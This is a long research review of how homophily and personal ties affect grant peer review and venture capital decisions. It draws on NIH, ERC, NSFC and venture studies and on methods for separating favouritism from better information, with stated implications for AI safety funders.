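# Homophily and Network Bias in Science Funding and Venture Capital, and What the Evidence Implies for AI Safety Grants

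## What homophily is and how grants and venture investments are decided

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others who resemble them. It shapes whom people marry, befriend at school, ask for advice at work and choose to fund. Scientists who review grant applications and investors who back young companies both favour people they have some link to. Much smaller funders may do the same, including those that pay for research on AI safety (work on keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm).

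The pattern appears in both science funding and venture capital. Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) matched almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, with the committees that judged them. When applicants in the same meeting had been cited by the same number of committee members, each additional permanent member among those who had cited an applicant raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. In venture capital, where investment firms buy stakes in young companies, *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found that one deal in three involves a founder and an investor from the same university.

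Neither number shows that anyone spent money badly. A reviewer who applies a lower standard to colleagues will fund more of them, but so will one who applies the same standard to everyone and recognises good work faster in her own field. The same pattern would appear if the strongest applicants happened to be the best connected. Telling these cases apart takes evidence on how the projects turned out.

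### Who is available and whom people prefer

*Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001), a much-cited review of the research, defines homophily as a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar people. The definition does not specify what causes the difference.

People's friends resemble them partly because of who is around. In an office where nine in ten employees are men, most of a man's work friends will be men even if he chooses them at random. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily. They use "inbreeding homophily" for any similarity beyond what random mixing in the available pool would produce. For race in the United States, this excess is large. In a national survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named one of another race, less than a seventh of the mixing that random choice would have produced.

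McPherson and colleagues warn against reading the excess as preference. People belong to schools, firms and clubs that are already sorted, and traits are often correlated. If two ethnic groups differ in education and people befriend others with their own level of education, friendships will split along ethnic lines even if nobody chooses friends by ethnicity. So how much of the pattern a researcher can attribute to preference depends on how narrowly they define the pool.

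The one-in-three figure for venture capital, for example, mixes both kinds of similarity. More than 40% of venture capitalists hold an MBA from Harvard, Stanford or Chicago, according to the data firm PitchBook, and if founders come from the same few places, many matches will arise without anyone looking for them. The average startup in Garfinkel and colleagues' data also had 2.3 founders and the average investment firm around seven lead partners, so a single deal can contain a dozen or more founder-partner pairs, and it counts as a match if just one pair shares a university.

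Garfinkel and colleagues estimated the remainder by comparing each actual deal with others the firm could plausibly have considered, meaning deals in the same state, industry, year and funding stage. Within that pool, a shared university raised the chance of an investment by 0.22 percentage points. They conclude that investors favour founders from their own university beyond what is explained by geography and the tendency of top schools to produce both founders and investors. The pool is an approximation because nobody outside the firm knows which startups it considered, and founders may well approach fellow alumni first.

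Studies in this field report effects either in percentage points, which are the difference between two percentages, or as relative changes, which divide that difference by the starting level. The average chance that a firm invested in any given candidate deal was about 2%, so an increase of 0.22 percentage points is equivalent to being roughly 10% more likely to invest. In a thousand candidate deals, 20 investments would become about 22. When the starting level is low, even a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative change. Li's 3.1% is also a relative change, so an applicant's chance of 20% would rise to about 20.6%.

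### Shared traits, acquaintance and intellectual closeness

In this report, a tie is any link between funder and applicant that a researcher can observe. It covers three relations that studies often merge.

Shared traits such as ethnicity, university and past employer are the easiest to study because databases record them, but they are weak evidence of whether two people know each other. Two graduates of a large university who attended twenty years apart, for example, have probably never met. In *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012) group shared ethnicity, schooling and past employers as "affinity", and treat two people who both hold degrees from top universities as similar in "ability". Two investors who both went to Stanford would count as similar in both affinity and ability.

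When people talk about networks, they usually mean personal acquaintance, but almost no dataset records it, so researchers infer it from circumstances. McPherson and colleagues report that schools, workplaces and voluntary organisations supply most of people's ties outside the family, so having passed through the same one is some evidence that two people know each other. Garfinkel and colleagues found that a shared university had a stronger effect on investment when founder and investor had attended in overlapping years, and a stronger effect still when they had gone to the same school within the university, especially the same MBA programme. A related effect, the advantage founders gain when investors from their university are active in their sector, weakened slightly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when alumni met less in person. These patterns suggest that the founders and investors knew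 each other, or at least moved in the same circles, though classmates in a big programme can still be strangers.

Intellectual closeness means working on the same questions with similar methods and similar views of what matters. Li measures this kind of closeness by counting a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. The two may share no background and may never have spoken. A reviewer who is close in this sense may have a strong opinion about whose field deserves money. Li quotes a reviewer's guide in which a neurotoxicologist imagines thinking, on a panel, "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science". Closeness can also work against the applicant if the reviewer sees them as a competitor.

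Evidence about one of these relations does not carry over easily to another. An investor learns very little about whether a product works from sharing the founder's ethnicity, but a reviewer who has followed an applicant's papers for years knows a good deal about whether the next project is likely to succeed. Findings on citation at the NIH are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a funder gives money to old friends.

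### An R01 application

The R01 is the NIH's main grant for a research project proposed by an investigator. When Li wrote, R01s accounted for half of all NIH grant spending, and the average award was $1.7 million over three to five years.

An application goes to a study section, a committee of scientists organised around a theme, and to the institute within the NIH that would pay for the work. In the years Li studied, a section typically had 15 to 30 permanent members on four-year terms and another 10 to 20 temporary ones. Applicants usually knew who most of the permanent members were. They could suggest a section, and usually got their first choice. An applicant with allies in one section can therefore ask for it, so a tie can matter before anyone has read the application. But most applications fit only one or two sections scientifically, which limits the choice.

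The NIH official who runs the panel then picks at least three members to read the application closely. According to Li, these members are chosen for intellectual fit, so some closeness between reviewer and applicant is likely from the start. In training slides, the NIH (2025) tells reviewers to report any conflict of interest as soon as they notice it, and according to the National Cancer Institute, a member with a conflict leaves the room at meetings. These rules address the ties that members declare but leave looser ones, such as having cited the applicant. They probably have to, because a small field would run out of reviewers if citing an applicant disqualified anyone.

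The assigned reviewers write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (best) to 9. These scores drive triage, which selects the applications that the whole panel will discuss. Normally about the top half advance, as NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) explains, though a surge in applications has temporarily reduced the share to about a third. One favorable reviewer can strongly affect triage. If three reviewers would each give a 4, but one gives a 2 instead because the applicant is a colleague, the average improves from 4 to 3.3, which could easily determine whether the panel discusses the application.

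At the meeting, the assigned reviewers explain their scores, the others ask questions, and then everyone votes. The final score is the average of the votes. If thirty people vote, a member who shifts her score by two points to favour an applicant changes the average by less than 0.07, so a biased vote alone has little effect. An assigned reviewer can move the average much more by persuading the other members, since she speaks first and knows the application best. Li found that permanent and temporary members had similar records as scientists but that permanent members had more influence, and her comparison relies on that difference.

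The score then goes to the institute. In Li's data, the institute funded applications in order of score until the money ran out, departing from that order in less than 4% of cases, so staff had little room to favour anyone. They have had more room since January 2026, when the NIH stopped allowing fixed score cut-offs. *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives* (Adams, Aklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that institute directors weigh merit together with mission, career stage, geography and the balance of the programme. A tie to programme staff could therefore matter more today than in the period Li studied.

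### A venture deal

Venture investors have no duty to read what strangers send them. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 investors at 681 firms and asked where their deals came from. Over 30% came through professional networks, another 20% from other investors and 8% from companies the firm had already backed. Investors found almost 30% themselves, and only 10% came from a company's managers contacting them. Connections therefore have much of their effect before investors compare applicants, and a founder without them may never be considered. Nobody has a list of the startups that never got an introduction comparable to the NIH's record of every application it turned down.

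A typical firm considers about 100 companies for each deal it closes. It meets the managers of about 25, takes roughly eight to a meeting of its partners, investigates four in depth and offers terms to one or two. One person in the firm initially handles each lead and decides whether the founders get a meeting, so a shared background could influence that decision with no colleague to object. The other partners get involved later, spending an average of 118 hours on due diligence and calling ten references. A partner who knows the founder's former colleagues will probably hear franker answers.

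Venture investors have quite a lot of room for personal judgement. In the survey, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, against 37% for all business-related factors together, and 44% of respondents said they often make gut decisions. The deciding group is also small, since the average firm has 14 employees, five of them senior investors. One enthusiastic partner therefore faces far fewer colleagues than a reviewer does on a study section.

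The investor who starts the deal often brings in others, and the group is called a syndicate. In *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers and colleagues describe this investor as picking particular individuals at other firms from a pool of possible partners. Homophily can enter a second time here, between two investors, even when neither has any link to the founder.

Members of a syndicate usually take seats on the company's board and then help run it. In the survey, 87% of investors said they give strategic guidance and 46% said they help hire employees. An NIH reviewer has no such role after the vote. This involvement makes investment outcomes harder to interpret, because when a company with a tied investor does well, the investor may have chosen well or may have helped more afterwards.

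The investment ends with an exit, when the investors sell their shares. The most prized exit is an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Many studies use IPOs to measure success because they tend to bring the highest returns. This measure is crude, since only 6% of the startups in Garfinkel and colleagues' sample reached an IPO, while other companies bought 26%, some presumably at a good price. The measure is still valuable because the people who buy shares in an IPO are outsiders with their own money at risk and no reason to care where the founder went to university.

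### Small philanthropic funders

A small philanthropic funder has fewer of these checks. Two or three people may find the applicant, assess the proposal and make the decision, often with no outside panel and no rival bidding for the same project. At the NIH, a reviewer's high score for a colleague is averaged with the rest of the panel's scores. A venture investor has to persuade the partners, and the market eventually tests the investment. At a small foundation, one conversation may be enough to approve a grant. This makes decisions quick, and a grantmaker who knows the field well can fund a good unusual idea without changing it to satisfy a committee. But there is no equivalent of an IPO to show years later whether the choice was right. The people best placed to judge the work are often friends or colleagues of those who funded it, so a funder could hold friends to a lower standard, or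 be very good at choosing grantees, for a long time without anyone noticing.

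## Three explanations for why connected applicants are funded more often

Connected applicants may win funding more often because of favouritism, because funders have better information about people they know, or because other applicants suffered earlier disadvantages. There is serious evidence for each.

### Favouritism

The standard economic account of favouritism comes from Gary Becker, who argued from the 1950s onwards that people will pay to act on their feelings about whom they deal with. Becker (1993), in *Nobel Lecture*, measures an employer's discrimination by the profit the employer gives up to avoid hiring members of a disliked group. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The decision-maker may predict everyone's performance correctly but sets a higher bar for the people she dislikes. In Goldberg's (1982) *Discrimination, Nepotism, and Long-Run Wage Differentials*, employers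 like one group instead of disliking the other. Favouritism among funders mostly looks like this. A funder who enjoys working with old colleagues, or feels loyal to them, accepts a project from them that she would turn down from a stranger.

Competition may not end this favouritism, even though an investor who backs weak companies out of friendship earns less than rivals who don't. Goldberg expected nepotistic firms to survive alongside neutral ones. Salamanca and Feld (2017), in *A Short Note on Discrimination and Favoritism in the Labor Market*, modelled firms with preferences for discrimination and favouritism, and concluded that markets eventually drive out the firms that discriminate but not the firms that favour. This is probably because an owner who enjoys favouring friends counts the enjoyment as part of the return, and so has no reason to leave the business. Foundations have no competitors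 to drive them out, so they don't face this pressure at all.

A funder can also favour friends without meaning to, because she overrates them. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) shows that a decision-maker with biased beliefs can make the same choices as one with biased tastes. In both cases, the funder accepts a lower chance of success from a friend's project than from a stranger's.

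The best evidence of favouritism in science comes from China. *Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) examines elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering between 2001 and 2013. A standing committee of 15 to 23 fellows oversees each department's election, and nominees who shared a home town with a committee member were 39% more likely to win. In the first round, when fellows send in evaluations by mail, home towns made no difference and nominees with stronger publication records did better. All of the home-town advantage arose in the final round, which fellows decide at a meeting in person, and publication records did not predict who won that round.

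Several details make it hard to attribute this advantage to good judgement. Home-town ties to fellows outside the committee or to other departments' committees had no effect. A fellow would probably know more about the ability of a nominee from the same university or employer than one from the same home town, but those ties had no robust effect either. Nominees with home-town ties had about the same records as other nominees, but among those elected, the ones with ties were about half as likely to have a publication with at least 100 citations. The advantage almost vanished after 2007, when the academies raised the share of votes a nominee needed from half to two-thirds and began to publish nominees' names.

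Fellows voting in an academy election are honouring past work that anyone can look up, so private knowledge of a nominee adds little. A funder deciding on a risky new project has much more to learn from knowing the applicant.

### Better information

Someone who has worked with an applicant may know whether the applicant finishes things, or how good the ideas behind a clumsy proposal are. A funder who knows this mostly about insiders could end up backing mostly insiders without wishing to favour them. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, showed that an employer is likely to hire from her own group if she can judge its members more accurately and picks the best prospect from a large pool. This holds even when she has no preference for her own group and everyone knows that the groups are equally good.

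Suppose, for example, that the average project has a 5% chance of success and a funder wants at least 10%. She can't tell strangers' projects apart, so she gives each one a 5% chance and funds none of them. Among her friends' projects, she can see that one in four has a 14% chance and the rest have 2%, which also averages 5%. She then funds a quarter of her friends and no strangers, although the two groups are equally good on average and she holds them to the same standard. If she wanted only 4%, she would fund every stranger and still only a quarter of her friends. Better information therefore helps insiders as a group mainly where funders reject most applicants, as they normally do in both grants and venture capital.

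Information also hurts weak applicants who have connections, because a funder who knows them well recognizes their weaknesses despite a polished application. Li used this to separate expertise from bias at the NIH, since expertise should help only strong applicants, whereas bias should help weak ones too.

A tie may also improve the work itself. *Does Social Proximity Enhance Business Relationships?* (Tumlinson and Hegde, 2016) models investors who read signals from their own ethnic group more precisely and cooperate with its members more easily after the deal. These investors can therefore require the same chance of success from every startup and still accept startups from their own group that look weaker on paper.

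The strongest evidence for the information explanation comes from bank lending. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, followed almost three million borrowers at a large state-owned bank in India. The bank regularly moves its officers between branches, so borrowers at one branch may deal with an officer of their own religion or caste one year and an outsider the next. When the officer belonged to the same group as the borrowers, the branch's new lending to that group rose by 6.5%. These borrowers were also 0.6 percentage points less likely to pay late, against an average of 8.6%, whereas favouritism should have made repayment worse.

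Borrowers from the loan officer's own group kept repaying better after the officer had left, so the officer had not been hiding bad loans by extending them. Loan sizes also varied more within that group, as expected if the officer could tell good borrowers from bad ones. Fisman and colleagues note that they can rule out only the forms of favouritism that would make an officer's loans perform worse. It is unclear how far the result extends to grants. A loan officer finds out fairly soon whether a borrower is repaying, and bad loans count against the officer. Grantmakers get slower and vaguer feedback, so they may never learn to use what they know about friends as well as these officers did.

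Information can also work against outsiders through statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses someone's group to predict how that person will perform. A funder who can't judge a stranger's proposal might rely on how projects from similar strangers have done. Even if her predictions are correct on average and she holds everyone to the same standard, an excellent applicant from a group with a poor average is at a disadvantage. Being accurate on average does not make this fair, or even legal. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) points out that American law mostly forbids police officers to use a driver's race to decide whom to search, even if doing so would make searches more efficient.

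### Earlier disadvantage

The third explanation is that connected applicants' applications differ from other people's, because they had different teachers, mentors, topics and early jobs. This could be true even if reviewers are fair and know nothing special about insiders. In what sociologists call cumulative advantage, early success brings resources that make later success more likely. A scientist who joins a good laboratory at 25 gets better equipment, co-authors and publications. By 40 she has a stronger record and knows more of the reviewers, because the same jobs gave her both, so her connections predict funding without causing it.

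Fisman and colleagues found that election to a Chinese academy more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming dean or president of a university. An institution that employed a fellow received an estimated $9.5 million a year in additional government funding. A scientist elected with the help of a home-town tie would later look like a stronger applicant, even to a reviewer who didn't know where the scientist grew up.

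The Indian bank data suggest a similar process for borrowers. Members of small minorities rarely get a loan officer from their own group, so they will tend to build up worse repayment histories than other borrowers, even if they were equally reliable to begin with. Credit scores don't account for who the lender was, so other lenders will charge them more. An applicant who has never had a sympathetic mentor or a well-matched funder could end up with a thin record in much the same way.

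Low expectations can do similar damage before anyone has a record. Becker describes how employers' and teachers' low opinion of a minority can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect little reward for training may train less. Access to a network can also depend on family. Garfinkel and colleagues found that deals with an investor from the founder's own university are more than twice as common when the founders come from universities that give weight to family legacy in admissions. Those universities have fewer students who are from underrepresented minorities, from poorer families, or the first in their family to attend college. Even if no investor favours fellow alumni, some founders will have had a much better chance of meeting an investor.

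Researchers usually test this explanation by comparing applicants with similar records. If the gap disappears, the reviewers probably didn't cause it. But past favours may have improved insiders' records. If so, an outsider with the same record as an insider probably achieved it with less help, and equal approval rates would hide the outsider's disadvantage.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, studied promotion to the Politburo, the top body of the Chinese Communist Party. After adjusting for differences in quality between cities and between colleges, they found that candidates who shared a home town or college with a Politburo member were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to be selected. They attribute the contrast with earlier research partly to this closer comparison. A candidate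 from a strong college tends to have both good prospects and well-placed fellow alumni, so a study that doesn't account for the college can overestimate how much the alumni helped.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what a researcher should see if each explanation were the only true one. "Near the bar" describes projects that only just got funded.

| Explanation | Approval rates | Later performance | Effect of hiding identities |
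|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Higher for tied applicants than for equally good strangers | Tied projects near the bar do worse | Gap shrinks and choices improve |
| Information advantage | Higher for strong tied applicants, lower for weak ones | Tied and untied projects near the bar do equally well | Gap shrinks and choices get worse |
| Earlier disadvantage | Higher for tied applicants overall, but equal for equal records | Tied and untied projects near the bar do equally well | Little changes, because records still differ |

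The last column depends on what the funder hides and on what a reviewer with ties to the applicant knows. A reviewer who knows the applicant personally can't use that knowledge when the name is hidden, but one who knows the applicant's subject still understands the proposal better than other readers do. If the funder also hides the applicant's whole record, some of the effects of earlier disadvantage will disappear too.

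All three explanations can be true at once. Li found both bias and expertise among NIH reviewers. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found a similar mixture in New York City's courts. It attributes about two-thirds of the gap in pretrial release rates between white and Black defendants to racial discrimination, with evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. The explanations can also reinforce one another, since a grant awarded as a favour in one round becomes part of the record that a fair reviewer sees in the next.

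A study that finds no difference in average performance between connected and unconnected applicants has not ruled out favouritism, because the effects of favouritism and better information can cancel out. A funder might pick out her strongest friends but also fund a few weak ones, so that on average the friends she funds do no better or worse than strangers. Garfinkel and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why an earlier study of mutual funds found that connections between fund directors and advisory firms had no significant effect on performance.

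### The outcome test and its weakness

Becker proposed what economists call the outcome test, a way to detect a double standard without knowing everything the decision-maker knew. His example was mortgage lending. Suppose a bank rejects Black applicants whom it would have accepted if they were white. The Black applicants who do get loans will have met a higher standard, so the bank should earn more on their loans than on loans to white borrowers. Richard Peterson had set out the argument in 1981, according to *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination* (Galster 1996). The test implies that if grant funders hold their friends to a lower standard, their friends' projects should turn out worse than the other projects they fund.

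The argument concerns projects near the bar, but researchers usually see averages over everything that got funded. Suppose every project needs a 10% chance of success to be funded, whoever proposes it. Half the funded insiders have a 10% chance and half have 40%, so on average 25% succeed. Half the funded outsiders have a 10% chance and half have 20%, so on average 15% succeed. A researcher who compared the averages would conclude that the funder was stricter with insiders, even though the bar is the same for both. The difference comes entirely from projects far above the bar, which is why statisticians call the problem infra-marginality.

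The same averages can hide favouritism. Suppose the funder lowers the bar for insiders, so that the weaker half of those it funds have only a 5% chance of success. Insiders then succeed 22.5% of the time, which is still more often than the outsiders' 15%. So even if a study finds that tied projects do better on average, the funder may still have accepted some of them as favours. Galster makes the same point with a hypothetical lender that, for one type of loan, requires a credit score of 25 from minority applicants and 20 from white ones. The minority borrowers it accepts average 45 and the white borrowers 47, so the test does not detect the discrimination.

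Simoiu and colleagues tried to fix the test by estimating the bar and the spread of applicants together. Using data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that comparing average success rates could mislead in practice as well as in theory. But their method has to assume a particular shape for the spread, and other shapes can give different answers.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, use a simpler test that combines approval rates and success rates. If funders approve one group less often, but its funded members succeed more often, that group probably faced a higher bar. Gaebler and Goel prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the applicants consistently rises or consistently falls as the estimated chance of success increases. This condition tends to hold when both groups are about equally hard to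 judge, and it held roughly in their data on lending, law schools, bail and policing.

Under the information explanation, insiders are easier to judge, so the condition may fail in the cases that matter here. Gaebler and Goel give an example in which a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone. It lends to 50% of one group, whose borrowers repay 62% of the time, and to 38% of the other, whose borrowers repay 67% of the time. The combined test would wrongly indicate discrimination against the second group, whose good and bad risks are easier to tell apart. If connected applicants win more often and also do better, the two comparisons conflict and the method is inconclusive.

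Even perfect knowledge of the projects near the bar might not show whether funders favour connected applicants. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2023) point out in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that decision-makers often care about things the researcher doesn't measure. A bail judge may consider whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed, as well as the risk of further crime. A funder may accept a lower chance of an important paper in order to train a young scientist or keep a small field alive. One group's grants near the bar could then do worse by the researcher's measure even if the funder showed no favouritism.

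Hull is more optimistic, partly because of a different definition of bias. In Hull's framework, different results near the bar do show that a decision-maker has failed to predict accurately the outcome she is supposed to care about. This works best where the law specifies the outcome, as it largely does for bail. A philanthropic funder usually has several aims and can change them, so Canay and colleagues' objection probably matters more there. On either view, the test does not detect accurate statistical discrimination, so, as Arnold and colleagues point out, passing it cannot show that a decision-maker has obeyed American anti-discrimination law.

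### Research designs that go further

To get beyond averages, venture capital researchers often begin by comparing real investor-company pairs with hypothetical ones, as Garfinkel and colleagues did. Tumlinson and Hegde paired investors with companies active in the same industry at the same time, then checked whether real pairs shared an ethnicity more often than hypothetical ones. This kind of comparison does not show why investors chose the companies they had ties to.

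Changes of personnel give a cleaner comparison because the tie appears or disappears while most other things stay the same. The Indian bank's rotation of officers is an especially good example, since the bank followed a fixed policy and borrowers did not choose their officers. Garfinkel and colleagues found that after a venture partner left, the firm's chance of investing in startups from that partner's university fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 68% of the average. Venture partners have more choice than the bank's officers about when they leave, but the result held for partners who had died, retired or left the industry, whose departures probably had little to do with the quality of their university's startups. This is good evidence that the partner's presence mattered. But a departing partner takes both friendships and knowledge along, so favouritism and information explain the drop equally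 well. Researchers still need to know how the investments turned out to separate the two explanations.

When applications are randomly assigned to evaluators, we can estimate how often projects near the funding bar succeed. Suppose two panels each receive 1,000 applications from connected applicants at random. The stricter panel funds 200, of which 50 succeed, and the more lenient panel funds 250, of which 55 succeed. The 50 additional grants produced five more successes, so connected applicants' projects near the bar succeed about 10% of the time. If the same calculation gives 20% for unconnected applicants, the panels were probably holding them to a higher bar.

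Researchers who study bail use this method where courts assign judges more or less at random. It works only if the lenient panel would have funded everything the strict one did, which might not be true if the panels have different tastes in science. Random assignment would also remove much of the problem of earlier disadvantage, since chance would decide which applicants met a reviewer they had a tie to. The NIH does not assign reviewers at random, so Li relied on the difference between permanent and temporary members instead.

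In the altered-names design, evaluators receive applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Bertrand and Mullainathan used it to test American employers, with names that suggested a white or an African American applicant. Any difference in response must come from the name, because the invented applicants have identical records. But a name can also suggest social class, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that this explained their results. The design can test whether reviewers favor applicants who seem to share their ethnicity or university, but it would be difficult to use to test the effect of acquaintance, because a researcher can't invent an applicant whom the reviewer already knows.

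### Projects that never got funded

To judge whether a funder chose well, researchers would also want to know how the rejected projects would have done with the money, but they almost never can. A bank has no repayment record for a loan it refused. A startup that fails after an investor turns it down may have been a bad idea, or it may have run out of cash. The counterfactual deals in Garfinkel and colleagues' study don't solve this problem, because another investor had funded every one of them.

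Scientific publishing partly solves this problem. Li used titles and abstracts to match unfunded NIH applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards. This was possible because R01 applicants have often nearly finished the work they propose. The problem is smaller for academy elections, since losing nominees also have publication records. But if a young charity or an independent researcher doesn't get a grant, they may drop the project and leave nothing to measure.

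The missing outcomes matter most when funders overlook good projects. A funder can see when a grant to a friend fails, but it can't see what a stranger's good project would have achieved if no one funded it. A funder that considers only people it already knows therefore cannot learn from its own records whether an open pool of applicants would have done better.

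## Whether grant reviewers favour applicants close to them

Most studies of real funding decisions find that reviewers give higher scores to applicants they have a tie to. The size of the advantage depends on the kind of tie. Reviewers whose only connection to an applicant is expertise in the same subject are often harsher than others.

### Colleagues on the panel

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) was the first paper to analyse reviewers' scores for postdoctoral fellowship applications, which funders usually keep secret. The applications were to Sweden's medical research council. Applicants from the same institution as a reviewer scored 0.22 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than others with similar records. Women scored lower than men with similar records. According to The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions*,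 Wennerås told a conference that a woman had to be 2.6 times as productive as a man to get the same score for scientific competence. The council then revised its criteria.

About ten years later, Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis on 280 newer applications to the council. The sex effect had reversed, with women scoring about 10% higher than men. But *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) reports that applicants who shared an institution with a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15%. After the first study, the council had to report on gender equality every year. This requirement may have changed how reviewers scored women without changing how they scored each other's colleagues.

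The council replied in the medical journal Läkartidningen that conflicts of interest and high scores could occur together without nepotism, and that finding the cause would take further research. This objection is fair, because a strong department is likely to employ both good applicants and scientists a council would invite to review, and publication counts don't capture everything that makes an applicant good.

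A much larger Canadian sample shows the same pattern. Between 2012 and 2014, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research received 11,624 applications for operating grants. For two-thirds of them, at least one panel member had a conflict of interest. These applications scored 0.09 points higher than the rest, on a scale with a maximum of 4.9, after adjusting for the applicant's citation record and past success in winning grants. Even a difference this small could affect who got funded, because funded and unfunded applications often differed by less than 0.1 points.

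The members with the conflict had left the room, so the higher scores came from reviewers whom the conflict rules treated as neutral. People who serve together for years may be generous to one another's colleagues. A reviewer may also favour someone from her own institution whom she has never met, in which case she has no conflict to declare.

### Compatriots at the European Research Council

All of these studies compare different applicants, so hidden differences in quality could explain at least part of the gap. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, avoid this problem by comparing the scores that different reviewers gave to the same proposal. Their data cover all 37,073 applications made between 2019 and 2023 to the European Research Council (ERC), the leading source of competitive funding for basic research in Europe. In the first round, about four panel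 members score each proposal separately before the panel meets. If the only Italian among them consistently scores Italian applicants higher than her colleagues do, and she isn't equally generous to other applicants, the quality of the proposals can't explain the difference.

Reviewers who shared the applicant's citizenship but worked in another country scored the project 0.075 points higher on a five-point scale. Those who worked in the same country as the applicant but held a different citizenship scored it 0.056 points higher. When both matched, the score was 0.164 points higher, or about a sixth of the typical spread in scores. Reviewers of the same gender as the applicant scored the project only 0.024 points higher. Reviewers from the institutions that win the most ERC grants did not favour applicants from other such institutions.

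Compatriots often work on similar topics or know the same people, so Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub checked whether intellectual closeness explained the result. They used a language model to compare each proposal with the reviewer's 20 most-cited papers, and looked for shared co-authors and research topics. Accounting for these links did not change the bonus for compatriots.

They also looked for signs that reviewers know more about compatriots, which should make them more willing to give compatriots both very high and very low scores. Reviewers who shared both country and citizenship with an applicant were about one percentage point more likely to give the top score, which was rare (4.7%), but slightly less likely to give the bottom one. This makes better information an unlikely explanation but does not rule it out, because a compatriot's knowledge could be one-sided. For example, foreign reviewers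 may underrate a good university they have never heard of, and a reviewer from that country would correct their mistake.

If one of four reviewers scores a proposal 0.164 points higher, the average rises by only about 0.04. But the whole panel makes the decision, and one more panel member who shares the applicant's country and citizenship is associated with a 1.0 percentage point higher chance of winning a grant, against an average of 14.2%. The panel figure is only a correlation, because each proposal goes before just one panel. Applicants from Germany, the UK, France, Italy and Spain meet compatriots on panels more often than other applicants, and Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub estimate that this gives them an advantage of 0.9 percentage points.

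### Former collaborators in China

The largest effect was found at the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which receives more applications than any other research funder. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, collected the names of about 9,000 panel members and the records of 233,433 grants. They count a researcher as connected to a panel member if the two have worked on the same NSFC grant before. Panel members had 42 such connections on average, more than half of them colleagues at the same institution.

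NSFC panels change from year to year, so Hu and Huang can compare the same networks with and without a connected member on the panel. In years when a panel member served, the people connected to that member won more than twice as many grants. The effect was much smaller in years when the member did not serve, and it almost disappeared when the member sat on a panel for a different field or type of grant. General prestige can't easily explain this, because a well-connected researcher would be just as prestigious in the years when the member did not serve.

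The size of the effect is puzzling, though. Outside experts first review applications by mail, and only about 30% reach the panel meeting. Between 62.5% and 77% of these finalists win funding, depending on the type of grant. If connected finalists would otherwise have won at these rates, a panel that approved every one of them could increase their grants by 60% at most. So either the connected finalists were much weaker than average, or some of the help came before the meeting. Having a friend on the panel probably didn't lead researchers to apply more often, since the foundation chose the members only days before the meeting and months after the deadline. But Hu and Huang have data only on approved grants, so they can't tell how many connected researchers applied.

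The result fits the elections to the Chinese academies, where home-town ties mattered only in the final round, which was held in person. Scientists who review for the NSFC also seem to trust meetings less than mail review. In a survey that Hu and Huang cite, 83% of them thought the mail review was fair, but only about half thought the panel meetings were.

### Reviewers who have cited the applicant

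A shared employer or an old collaboration combines personal loyalty with knowledge of someone's work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied NIH reviewers who had cited the applicant, a tie based much more on knowledge of the work. She built a model to separate the reviewers' knowledge from their preferences.

In the model, a committee relies on one reviewer's advice. It can fund a project or put the money to another use worth U. The reviewer sees a signal of the project's quality, Q, and the signal is more precise if the project is in her own area. She also gets a personal benefit, B, when the committee funds work in her area. She recommends an unrelated project if she expects its quality to be above U, but recommends a related one if

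expected Q > U − B.

Suppose the money could do 10 units of good elsewhere, and a reviewer's bias leads her to add 2 units to the value of any project in her area. She expects three such projects to do 6, 9 and 14 units of good, so she recommends the last two. The committee would reject the project worth 9 if it knew what she knew, but it should still follow her advice because the two projects average 11.5. If her bias were 5 units, she would recommend all three, which average 9.7, and the committee would do better to ignore her and fund none of them. A reviewer's advice can therefore be useful despite moderate bias, but a large enough bias makes it useless even if she knows everything.

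To tell bias and expertise apart, Li checks whether a tie helps every applicant or only the strong ones. In its simplest form, her estimate of an application's chance of funding is

chance = a + b × quality + c × tie + d × (tie × quality),

plus adjustments for the applicant's record and the meeting. A positive c is evidence of bias, and a positive d is evidence of expertise.

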